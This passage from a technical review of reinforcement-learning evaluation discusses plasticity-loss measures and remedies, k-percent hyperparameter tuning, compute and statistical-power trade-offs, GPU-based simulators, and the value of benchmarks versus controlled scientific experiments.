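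Each measure can mislead on its own. An agent that learns nothing shows zero forgetting. Forward transfer is very sensitive on easy tasks because its denominator is small. A fall in average success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a forward transfer of −1, but a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 gives only −0.14. Wołczyk and colleagues left out trivial tasks for this reason. They found that many methods controlled forgetting but made forward transfer worse, and they argue that the field had focused too much on forgetting.

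The reference runs also roughly double the computation, so *CORA* (2021), a platform for comparing continual agents, avoids them. It instead compares the agent's score on a task before training on that task with a random agent's score. This measures how well old skills work on a new task immediately, not whether they speed up learning.

Measuring forgetting and forward transfer requires a list of tasks with known boundaries. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) notes that these metrics are not well defined when the boundaries are blurry. A researcher studying gradual drift can still use lifetime reward and dynamic regret.

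### The comparison with a fresh network

Agent A's negative forward transfer suggests loss of plasticity, but doesn't prove it. A more direct test is to train two copies of the agent on the new task, one starting from its old weights and the other from random weights, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. If the copy that started from random weights ends up performing better, the old network has lost some of its ability to learn.

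Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject, build their definition on this comparison. Leaving out their term for remedies, it is

$$C = L_{\text{new}}\big(O(\theta)\big) - L_{\text{new}}\big(O(\theta_{\text{init}})\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for random ones, $O$ for the training procedure and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the new task. A positive $C$ means that the old network has lost plasticity.

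In reinforcement learning, the comparison also reflects differences in the data each agent collects. An agent that starts the new task with a fixed habit may explore badly and collect little useful experience, even if its network could still learn from better data. Training both networks on the same recorded data removes this difference. Another check is plasticity injection, which adds fresh trainable weights without changing the agent's behaviour at that moment. Klein and colleagues point out that if performance then improves substantially, loss of plasticity was limiting the agent's performance.

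The comparison can also miss a real loss of plasticity. If the old task resembles the new one, what the network learned earlier may make up for its reduced plasticity, and it will perform as well as the fresh network. The test is clearest when the earlier learning is useless for the new task, and when training lasts long enough for the fresh network to make up for its lack of earlier training.

### Three kinds of shift

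Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the reset comparison systematically to PPO. Most earlier work on remedies had used supervised learning or off-policy agents such as DQN. Their main environment was a grid maze in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training had ten rounds, with five seeds per condition, and the first round was long enough for a fresh agent to converge. They changed the data between rounds in three ways:

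- **Permute** shuffles the parts of the image, in the same way for all 100 mazes in a round.
- **Window** replaces the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
- **Expand** adds 100 new mazes and keeps the old ones.

Under permute and window, agents that kept their weights earned clearly less in later rounds than agents that started each round with new ones. Under expand, keeping old weights helped somewhat on the training mazes but hurt performance on unseen mazes. The window and expand results are surprising because all the mazes come from the same distribution, so one might expect earlier training to help. The results on CoinRun, a Procgen game, were largely consistent with these.

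Several remedies that had worked elsewhere failed with PPO. In the mazes, under all three shifts (permute, window and expand), plasticity injection did worse than leaving the network alone, and resetting the final layer also failed. CReLU helped under window and expand but not under permute. Remedies that continually pull the weights towards their initial distribution did best, especially a soft version of shrink and perturb that makes a tiny adjustment after every gradient step. Layer normalisation restored performance on the training mazes but was inconsistent on new ones, and combining it with soft shrink and perturb worked best overall.

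The comparison between remedies is less certain than the finding that PPO loses plasticity. Juliani and Ash chose each remedy's strength under the permute shift, so the settings may suit the other two shifts less well. Their version of CReLU halved the number of weights in the affected layers to keep the layer outputs the same size, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Some remedies acted only when a round ended, so using them required knowing when the data changed.

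Later work has made a general ranking of remedies look less likely. Klein and colleagues report that layer normalisation greatly helps SAC on the Control Suite's Dog tasks but hurts performance on Meta-World, and that ReDo helps DQN on Atari but other regularisers beat it with PPO. They still find that general techniques such as layer normalisation often beat remedies designed for plasticity. In experiments with noisy control tasks, Bordne and Biedenkapp found the greatest loss of plasticity very early in training. In one of their hardest settings, plain SAC's value estimates also diverged, and training never recovered. A remedy that acts only when the task changes could come too late for such an agent.

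### Looking inside the network

Resetting and retraining networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers also record properties of the network that might indicate a loss of plasticity. Yuan and colleagues include several of these measures in Plasticine.

A dormant unit is one whose output is very weak compared with the rest of its layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and the layer has $H$ units, the unit's score is

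$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

The unit counts as dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, only the last is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$. The score is relative, so it would not change if every output in the layer shrank a hundredfold.

The fraction of active units is the share whose output is above zero. Among $N$ units with activations $a_n(x)$, it is

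$$\mathrm{FAU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_n(x)>0],$$

usually averaged over many inputs. It suits networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones unchanged. But a ReLU unit that is positive for every input has become purely linear and no longer helps the network represent complicated functions, although this measure counts it as healthy. With CReLU, half the outputs are active by design, so the measure carries no information.

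Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the network's internal features use. A low rank means that the network gives different situations similar descriptions, which makes it hard to assign them different values. Researchers collect the features for many inputs in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_q$ and compute

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{q} p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

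Four equal singular values give a rank of 4. If their shares are 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the rank is about 1.3. Klein and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the smallest number of singular values that make up a set share of the total, such as 99%. The second example still has rank 4 by that definition. Yuan and colleagues call a nearly identical quantity "stable rank", so a paper needs to state its formula.

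Weight change is the distance between the network's weights at two points in training. Yuan and colleagues give no formula for it, but a natural choice is $\lVert\theta_t - \theta_{t'}\rVert_2$. The gradient norm measures the strength of the learning signal across all groups of weights $\theta_p$:

$$\mathrm{GN} = \Big(\sum_p \lVert\nabla_{\theta_p} L\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Small values of either are ambiguous. The network may be unable to learn, or it may have already learned what there is to learn.

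### A direct probe of plasticity

Bordne and Biedenkapp measure the ability to learn directly by giving a copy of the network a small new problem. If $L(\theta \mid D)$ is the loss on a probing dataset $D$, and $U(\theta, T)$ gives the weights after $T$ training steps on it, plasticity is

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta \mid D) = \frac{L(\theta \mid D) - L(U(\theta,T)\mid D)}{L(\theta \mid D)}.$$

If $T$ steps reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, the network has removed 60% of it and its plasticity is 0.6.

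The method adapts a 2023 probe by Lyle and colleagues, which asks the network to fit a rapidly varying function plus a constant equal to the network's average prediction. The starting loss then depends on the shape of the function the network has already learned. A network whose predictions vary widely starts further from the targets than one with nearly constant predictions. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead add a random offset to each of the network's own predictions:

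$$y = f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[0, 2\pi].$$

The average of $\sin^2(\epsilon)$ is 0.5, so with squared error the starting loss is about 0.5 per output for every network. This makes scores from different points in training easier to compare. The scores still depend on $T$ and the optimiser's settings, so both must be the same for all agents. The probe tests whether a network can fit arbitrary targets, not whether what it learns will generalise.

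### How well the measures predict performance

The evidence for these measures is inconsistent. Juliani and Ash compared five of them with the change in reward between the first and last rounds. The overall size of the weights and the number of dead units, which never produce a positive output, correlated significantly with reward. Gradient norm and weight change did not, although earlier off-policy studies had found that they did. In a regression on all five measures, weight size and gradient norm predicted training reward, but the number of dead units no longer did. For reward on unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained significant. The measures overlap so much that the apparent importance of each depends on which others are in the analysis.

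Effective rank has a similar problem. Klein and colleagues describe a large study of learning from fixed datasets in which the relation between effective rank and performance changed with the learning rate and activation function. Only a collapse to a very low rank reliably identified poor agents. They therefore leave both rank and dormant units out of their proposed standard set of measures, which consists of weight norms, gradient measures and the curvature of the loss. They think dormant units result from optimisation problems that gradient norms capture better. This judgement is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the field has mostly found correlations rather than causes.

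The direct probe of plasticity doesn't consistently predict scores either. On quadruped-run, most runs that failed to beat a random agent had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more plastic runs tended to score higher. The relation was weaker on humanoid-walk, where agents that had lost only a little plasticity often failed under strong noise. On the easier walker-run, higher plasticity went with slightly lower scores. An agent that has found a good policy may not need much plasticity in a task that never changes, so final return in a fixed task is a weak test of the probe.

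These studies also mostly relate performance to measurements from the same stretch of training, so they don't show that the measurements predict performance. If diverging value estimates damage both the policy and the network, plasticity and return will fall together even if neither causes the other. A stricter test would record each measure just before a change and check how well it predicts the reward lost during relearning. The test would compare seeds of a single method, since differences between methods could otherwise produce the correlation. Until such evidence exists, these measures can help explain a drop in return but can't replace return for ranking methods.

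### Tuning on the first k percent

Even with a good lifetime score, the experimenter can make an agent look adaptable by tuning it on the whole lifetime. The chosen learning rate then suits changes that the agent has yet to meet. An operator who installs an agent in a water treatment plant can't run the plant for years, pick the best settings and start again. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, therefore restrict tuning to the beginning:

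1. Fix the lifetime of $n$ steps and the percentage $k$.
2. Run every hyperparameter configuration for only $\lfloor 0.01kn \rfloor$ steps, with several seeds.
3. Choose a configuration by its performance in that window, for instance over the last 10% of it.
4. Freeze the configuration, start new agents and run them for all $n$ steps.
5. Report performance over the whole lifetime.

The rule applies on top of an equal tuning budget, so every method also needs the same $k$ and the same number of configurations.

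Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN in three environments and SAC in one, with ten seeds for the full runs.

| Environment | Agent | Lifetime | Tuning window | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | DQN | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps ($k=1$) | two entries of the observation swap every 10,000 steps |
| Cart-pole without resets | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 ($k=1$) | nothing |
| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 ($k=20$) | some objects' rewards alternate between −1 and 2 every 150,000 steps |
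| Quadruped | SAC | 1 million | 10,000 ($k=1$), after 10,000 random steps | the task switches from walking to running halfway |

In Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and in Cart-pole, DQN's performance collapsed after the tuning window. Mesbahi and colleagues tried three selection rules, including one that chose the configuration whose worst seed performed best, and none prevented the collapse. In Jelly Bean World, the agent tuned on 20% of its lifetime did better at first than one with default settings, but worse over the whole lifetime. Tuned SAC learned to walk sooner than SAC with default settings, but its performance dropped at the switch to running, and it learned almost nothing about the new task.

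The selected settings help explain this. Tuning on short windows favoured high learning rates and little exploration, which bring quick gains but hurt performance later. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the lifetime chose a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it chose 0.0001. In Cart-pole, the agent tuned on 1% of its lifetime acted randomly 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent tuned on its whole lifetime.

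The SAC result may also be due to the size of the replay memory. The search allowed at most 10,000 transitions, while the default is 1,000,000. The benefit of a larger memory would hardly appear within 10,000 training steps, but it could be large over a million. The comparison with the default agent therefore doesn't isolate the effect of choosing settings early.

### Which remedies held up

Remedies for loss of plasticity often prevented or reduced the collapse, but the best remedy differed between environments. In Catch, all worked well except layer normalisation, which failed under two of the three selection rules. In Cart-pole, layer normalisation was the most reliable. In Jelly Bean World, layer normalisation did worst, and regenerative regularisation, which penalises distance from the initial weights, did best. The same penalty made SAC worse on the quadruped, where CReLU combined with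 weight normalisation helped most.

PT-DQN performed most consistently of the DQN agents. It splits the value estimate between a permanent network, which changes slowly, and a transient one, which it resets periodically. It did well in Catch, was fairly steady in Cart-pole and improved on plain DQN in Jelly Bean World. Mesbahi and colleagues did not test it with SAC because it works only with methods that estimate the value of each action.

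### Does the result depend on the window?

One objection is that $k$ is arbitrary. Mesbahi and colleagues tested eight values from 1 to 100 with DQN in Catch and Cart-pole, and lifetime performance improved as the window grew. The choice of $k$ can also change how remedies rank. In Jelly Bean World, CReLU did badly with a 1% window and better with longer ones, while layer normalisation did fairly well at 1% and worst at 20%, so a researcher who chose $k$ after seeing these results could favour either method.

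A related objection is that a tuning window without any change can't show whether a configuration adapts. This applies to the quadruped experiment, in which the agent never had to run during tuning, but it can't explain the other collapses. In Catch, the window contained about ten changes and DQN still failed afterwards. DQN also failed in cart-pole, which never changes. In both cases, the more likely cause is that the settings suited a short training run, the same mismatch between training lengths that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found on Atari.

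The experiments are therefore good evidence that early success does not reliably predict long-term stability, but weaker evidence about how well agents adapt to new rules. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the window at 100,000 steps and vary the schedule so that the window contains no changes, one change or ten. An environment that never changes would show how much of the later decline comes from the run's length alone.

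K-percent tuning can also use far more data than k percent of one lifetime, because every configuration gets its own window. Mesbahi and colleagues list hyperparameter values for DQN in Catch that give 960 combinations. With ten seeds each and a 1% window, a full search takes 960 million steps, or 96 times the agent's lifetime. An operator with access to one plant for 1% of its working life could try only one configuration for that long, or divide the time among several. K-percent tuning in a simulator limits what the experimenter can learn about the agent's later life, but it doesn't reproduce the operator's shortage of data.

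Sensitivity to $k$ can still be informative when a paper reports several values chosen in advance. The operator doesn't know how long the agent will run, or whether the trial period will include a typical change. In Cart-pole, layer normalisation and PT-DQN performed about equally well whatever the length of the tuning window, while CReLU needed a long one. Two methods with the same score after full-lifetime tuning could need windows of very different lengths, and the one that needs only a short window would be much easier to deploy.

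## What a rigorous comparison costs and what it can show

Suppose a researcher compares two methods on ten environments, sets up each environment at four levels of change, and trains 50 agents for every combination. This takes 2 × 10 × 4 × 50 = 4,000 runs. At five hours per run on one graphics processor (GPU), that comes to 20,000 GPU hours, or about 104 days on eight GPUs running continuously.

Tuning takes another 4,800 runs, more than the comparison itself, if each method has 20 configurations and the researcher runs each one three times in every environment at every level. Tuning only on the fixed level takes 1,200 runs, but the search then doesn't favour configurations that cope well with change.

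Large laboratories have run experiments on this scale before. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate that the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU hours, based on 57 games, five runs per game and five days per run. That covers one agent and no tuning. Testing six more versions, each without one of Rainbow's improvements, would take another 205,200 hours at the same rate. One suitable GPU cost about $6,000 at the time, roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America, so the standard benchmark limited who could take part.

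### What a smaller design loses

The power formula gives the smallest true gap that each design has an 80% chance of detecting. The table lists these gaps in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of normalised scores between runs, which is assumed to be the same in every environment.

| Design | Runs | GPU hours | Gap in one environment, one level | Gap in the average over environments, one level | Change in the average gap between two levels |
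|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 10 runs instead of 50 | 800 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 runs instead of 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 2 environments instead of 10 | 800 | 4,000 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 level instead of 4 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.18 | not measurable |

The last column matters most for a study of changing environments. To test whether a method's lead grows when the rules start to change, the researcher has to compare its lead under fixed rules with its lead under changing rules, and each estimate has its own error. That doubles the variance, so detecting a change in the lead takes twice as many runs as detecting a lead of the same size.

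Ten runs on ten environments and 50 runs on two cost the same and measure the average equally well. They are not equally good evidence about other environments, though. Suppose that the true lead itself varies from one environment to another with standard deviation $\tau$. With $M$ environments and $N$ runs per method in each, the variance of the estimated average lead is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{MN}.$$

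More runs shrink only the second term. If $\tau = 0.5\sigma$, the standard error is $0.17\sigma$ for the full design, $0.21\sigma$ with ten runs on ten environments and $0.38\sigma$ with 50 runs on two. A researcher who wants to generalise to other environments should therefore reduce the number of runs before the number of environments. Even the larger standard errors understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the environments are a random sample from a wider class, and no existing suite is.

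Cutting the fixed level makes it impossible to tell an agent that adapts badly from one that learns badly, and cutting the drifting level limits the results to sudden switches.

### Simulators that run on graphics processors

Conventionally, the environment runs on CPUs and the neural network on a GPU, so the program has to move data between them at every step. Newer simulators run thousands of copies of the environment on the GPU itself.

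*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote at least 45 Atari games this way. The 15 games tested reach at least a million steps per second on one GPU, against at most 360,000 for the fastest conventional program on 128 processor cores. PPO finishes 100 million steps in under an hour from screen images, and in under 17 minutes from a list of objects and their positions. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of about 340,000 to a million steps per second on three CRAX robot tasks, 25 to 180 times the peak of an older safety benchmark on the same machine. They estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one GPU, compared with nearly a year for the older benchmark.

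PPO takes 13 minutes per run on one of the CRAX tasks. At that speed, the 4,000 runs would take about 870 GPU hours instead of 20,000. Not every task allows such a speedup. The surgical robot simulator in *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reaches 2.03 million steps per second on pole balancing but only 8,860 when the robot pushes a soft body. *JAXenstein* (2026), a suite of first-person mazes, is about three times as fast as its older counterpart.

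A faster simulator also shortens a run by less than its speedup, because the agent still has to learn. *Isaac Lab* (2025) therefore defines throughput as the number of environment steps divided by the sum of simulation and learning time. If a five-hour run spends four hours on simulation, a simulator 100 times faster shortens the run to just over an hour and the whole design to about 4,160 GPU hours. If the run spends one hour on simulation, the same simulator shortens it by less than 20%.

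The measured speedup also depends on which older program is used for comparison. *Assistax* (2025) reports 20 minutes for a training run that took about 8.3 hours in an earlier suite, but calls the comparison "indicative rather than controlled" because the two also used different training code. Well-written conventional code can be fast. *Octax* (2025) cites up to a million Atari frames per second for one such program, or 250,000 decisions per second at a frame skip of 4.

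A GPU gets its speed from running many copies of an environment at once. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports that an older GPU ran Pong at about 2,500 steps per second with one copy and 2.9 million with 4,096, while an ordinary laptop processor ran one copy at 30,200. A single run of an agent that learns from one uninterrupted stream of experience therefore gains nothing from the GPU. Researchers can still fill the GPU with runs that use different seeds and configurations, as *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends for large experiments.

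Training one agent on thousands of copies of the environment at once changes the method. Delfosse and colleagues used 2,048 copies for their fast PPO runs on screen images. Each copy supplies fewer than 50,000 of the 100 million steps, and settings that suited a handful of copies may no longer work well. A fast benchmark can therefore favour methods that use large batches well, even if they learn less from each step.

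A rewritten game is also a new environment. Delfosse and colleagues did not try to reproduce the original games exactly. In their check on 15 games with three seeds, PPO's learning curves had similar shapes in the rewritten and original versions, and its final returns were of the same order of magnitude. This is close enough to compare two methods within the new version, but not to compare its scores with published Atari scores.

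AI coding agents have made it cheaper to rewrite environments. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), they produced a version of Pong in which PPO trains 42 times as fast as in an already efficient program, and a version of HalfCheetah that matches the speed of Google's hand-optimised simulator. Researchers still have to confirm that the new code follows the original rules. Delfosse and colleagues had one language model extract each game's rules from the manuals and another compare the code with them, then had people play the original and rewritten games side by side.

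### Small games and representative subsets

*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) reduces five Atari games to a 10 × 10 grid. The agent receives a separate layer for each kind of object, such as the ball or the bricks, so it does not have to learn to recognise them from pixels. The games keep the general mechanics of the originals and much of the difficulty of connecting actions with delayed rewards. Obando-Ceron and Castro needed 12 to 14 hours for a MinAtar run, whereas an Atari run takes about five days on the same type of GPU. Recent work such as *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses all five MinAtar games and eight Octax games as additional tests.

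Another way to reduce compute is to keep the same environments but run fewer of them, as Atari-5 does with less than a tenth of the compute for the full set. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) extended that approach beyond Atari to evaluate programs that tune hyperparameters automatically. They ran 256 configurations of PPO, DQN and SAC with ten seeds each, on up to 21 environments, and looked for the subset that best predicts a configuration's average rank. The rank correlation was 0.95 for PPO with five of 21 environments, 0.92 for DQN with five of 13, and 0.94 for SAC with four of eight.

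Testing one tuning program with 32 configurations and ten seeds takes 937 GPU hours on these subsets, compared with 8,163 on the full set with Stable-Baselines3. The full set would take about 2,280 hours with Becktepe and colleagues' own code, based on the times they report for a single pass, so faster code accounts for more of the saving than the choice of environments. Finding the subsets took 32,588 GPU hours, which is about as much as they save over 24 evaluations compared with running the full set with the same code.

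The high correlations were measured on configurations of three known algorithms. They don't show that the subsets would rank a new algorithm correctly, especially one designed for a difficulty that the chosen environments lack. Becktepe and colleagues also warn that averaging over fewer environments may increase the variance, so some of the time saved has to go to extra runs.

### Whether findings from small tasks carry over

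Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions about Rainbow without Atari. They added each improvement to DQN, and removed each from Rainbow, using 100 runs on four classic control tasks and ten runs on the five MinAtar games.

An agent with all the improvements still did best overall. Learning the whole distribution of returns had helped on Atari, but that finding did not hold on the small tasks. There, adding it to plain DQN sometimes hurt, for instance on Acrobot and on MinAtar's Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped. Results also differed between the two groups of small tasks, as a version of Rainbow that represents the distribution differently did worse than the original on the control tasks but better on every MinAtar game except Freeway.

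Another finding from small tasks also held on large ones. DQN usually trains with the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than the squared error does. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that the squared error worked much better on all their small tasks, where they used the Adam optimiser. They then tested both losses with both optimisers on 60 Atari games, with five runs each, and Adam with the squared error was far better than the usual combination. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better, which explains the original choice.

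The evidence is mixed, and it comes from a study in which the conclusions to look for were already known. Small tasks are useful for generating candidate findings and measuring them precisely. On the control tasks, ten runs left the confidence intervals too wide to decide anything, and increasing the number to 100 took little extra compute. But the small-task results gave no indication in advance that the finding about the loss would hold on Atari and the one about distributions would not.

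Research on automatically discovered learning rules suggests that variety in training levels can partly make up for their small size. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that rules trained on a larger number of small random levels did better on three of four MinAtar games. The choice of levels also mattered, since on Asterix a handcrafted set gave better results than 1,024 random levels.

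### Which method won, and why

Jordan and colleagues, whose simulations showed that ranking close competitors can take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment, doubt that the field will ever devote enough computation to rigorous benchmarks. Their deeper objection, which would remain even with unlimited computation, is that a benchmark shows which method scored higher but not why. Knowing why helps researchers design the next method or predict whether this one will work elsewhere. Jordan and colleagues want controlled experiments on how methods work, which they call scientific testing, to become the main form of evidence.

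The objection that rigorous comparisons take too much compute is weaker than the one that they don't explain why a method does better. A few runs are enough to establish a large gap between two methods, and if it takes a thousand runs to tell them apart, few users have reason to care which is better.

As an example, Jordan and colleagues studied exploration in a grid of four rooms. One goal is ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, and another is 17 steps away and worth 10. A third of the time, the agent moves as if it had chosen one of the other three actions. The learner is Sarsa(λ), a classical method, so no neural network complicates the results. They gave it two ways to explore. The first, intrinsic motivation, adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried:

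$$b(s,a) = \beta\, n(s,a)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of earlier tries of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 5$, the bonus is 5 after one try, equal to the reward for the nearer goal, and still 0.5 after 100 tries.

The alternative is to restart episodes in places the agent has seldom visited. If $n(s)$ counts visits to a state, an episode begins there with probability

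$$\mu(s) = \frac{1/n(s)}{\sum_{s'} 1/n(s')},$$

where the sum covers only states that the agent has already reached. If it has reached two states, one 10 times and the other 90 times, it starts in the rarer one 90% of the time.

They ran each condition 100 times. When they varied $\beta$ from 0 to 5, a larger bonus led to more varied behaviour, though the effect faded as the counts grew. When the bonus was too small, the agent settled for the nearby goal. With $\beta = 5$, it practically ignored both goals until the bonus had shrunk. A useful $\beta$ therefore depends on the size of the rewards, which the agent has no information about beforehand.

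Agents that combined restarts with the bonus spent more time in the farthest room than agents with the bonus alone, for both values of $\beta$ and however noisy the moves were. Part of this difference follows from the method's definition, since it places agents in rarely visited states.

The last experiment is the most informative. A benchmark would have recorded the return from the start state. Jordan and colleagues also measured how far the agent's value function $v^\pi$, its expected return from each state, was from the best possible one $v^*$ over all states:

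$$\lVert v^\pi - v^* \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_s \left(v^\pi(s)-v^*(s)\right)^2}.$$

Restarts improved the policy over a larger part of the grid than the bonus did, and worked about as well as starting every episode in a random state. This suggests that controlling where episodes begin is a likely reason for the improvement. None of the methods came close to $v^*$ everywhere. Jordan and colleagues suspect this is because the learning rate never decreases, but leave testing that to another experiment.

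A ranking by return could have favoured either method, depending on $\beta$, and would not have shown the dependence on reward size or the difference far from the start. But the explanation has so far been shown to hold only for one small grid. In a large game the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so a neural network has to estimate the visit counts, and poor estimates could make a sound method perform badly. Restarts also require a simulator that can restore earlier states.

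Scientific tests can also be done at large scale. If a researcher has enough compute for only one long run, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing the agent partway through, switching the exploration method for a short time, measuring the effect and restoring the saved agent. This tests what a method does during learning and takes a fraction of the compute that complete runs need.

### What a saturated suite is still good for

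Some agents now beat the human reference on Atari after two hours of play, and further improvements are hard to find. Researchers therefore have a reason to move to newer suites, where gains come more easily. Castro argues that this confuses using a benchmark to produce better agents with using it to understand methods. Nobody needs better Atari players, but researchers do need to understand their methods, and a familiar suite has advantages for that.

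Reviewers know the games and their quirks, and researchers can compare which games a method improves on with a decade of earlier results. The suite is also easy to extend. One extension shows the agent only part of the screen, another gives it objects instead of pixels, and a third replaces the discrete joystick with continuous movement. The third uses the same emulator, so researchers can compare agents with discrete and continuous actions on the same games.

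Results from JAXtari support Castro's view. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 games and then tested it, without further training, on versions with altered graphics, rules or rewards. Scores fell in most cases, including some where the change made the game easier. PPO had therefore relied partly on details of the original games. The simplified games are the better evidence of this, because a lower score is harder to interpret when the change alters the goal.

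Saturation weakens rankings because scores can't distinguish two methods that both reach the maximum in Pong. Familiarity is also a problem, because researchers developed DQN and many of its successors on Atari games. A mechanism that explains how these methods behave on Atari may therefore be particular to methods that suit Atari.

### Benchmarks as checks of scale and generality

An explanation from a small grid can be correct and still make no difference in a large task. Jordan and colleagues accept this and would keep benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks", with weaker claims and looser standards. The finding about DQN's loss function shows why such checks matter, because without the 60 Atari games it would have been shown only on small tasks.

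Benchmarks matter more when a method comes from a search rather than from a person's reasoning. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that mutates loss functions, trains agents with them on simple environments that need no GPU, and tests the best candidate on environments outside the search. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, present a learning rule from a much larger search. The paper notes *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) report that the rule found on Atari beat earlier human-designed rules there and also worked on Procgen and two other suites that the search had not used. A search over more varied environments produced a stronger rule.

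The results on new suites are the main reason to believe that such a rule works beyond Atari. Oh and colleagues also examined what the rule's predictions represent, and found that they signal upcoming large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness. That analysis helps explain the rule, but a user could rely on the transfer results without it.

A wide benchmark can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Hundal and colleagues found the mismatched time limit in implementations of PPO only after scores differed on particular games. A controlled experiment starts from a hypothesis, and unexplained benchmark results are a good source of hypotheses.

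### Matching the claim to the design

| Claim | What the design needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: the method can solve this task | one successful run, and the number of attempts | how often it succeeds, and whether simpler methods would too |
| Ranking on named tasks | equal tuning, the same environment settings, and enough fresh runs for the gap in question | the order on any other task |
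| General advantage | the same, on many varied environments that played no part in designing or tuning the method | the reason for the advantage, and the exceptions |
| Explanation | an experiment that changes the supposed cause, holds the rest fixed, and could have come out against the explanation | whether the effect matters in larger tasks |

A single successful run is enough for a demonstration, which only has to establish that success is possible. Jordan and colleagues suggest describing most small benchmark studies as examples of what can happen. Showing a general advantage requires more environments, because extra runs on the same few games do not reduce the term $\tau^2/M$. An explanation may need only one environment, but a higher score on it is not enough, since several causes could produce it.

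A group with 2,000 GPU hours can do 400 of the five-hour runs. Covering the whole design leaves five runs per combination, which is too few to rank the methods in any single environment unless the gap is very large. With all 400 runs on the fixed level, each method gets 20 per environment, enough to detect an average lead of $0.28\sigma$, but the group would learn nothing about the effect of change. To test whether the lead depends on change, the group could use only the fixed level and frequent switches, with ten runs per combination. It would detect a shift of $0.56\sigma$ or more in the average lead, and could use a small grid, where runs take little compute, to find out what causes the shift.
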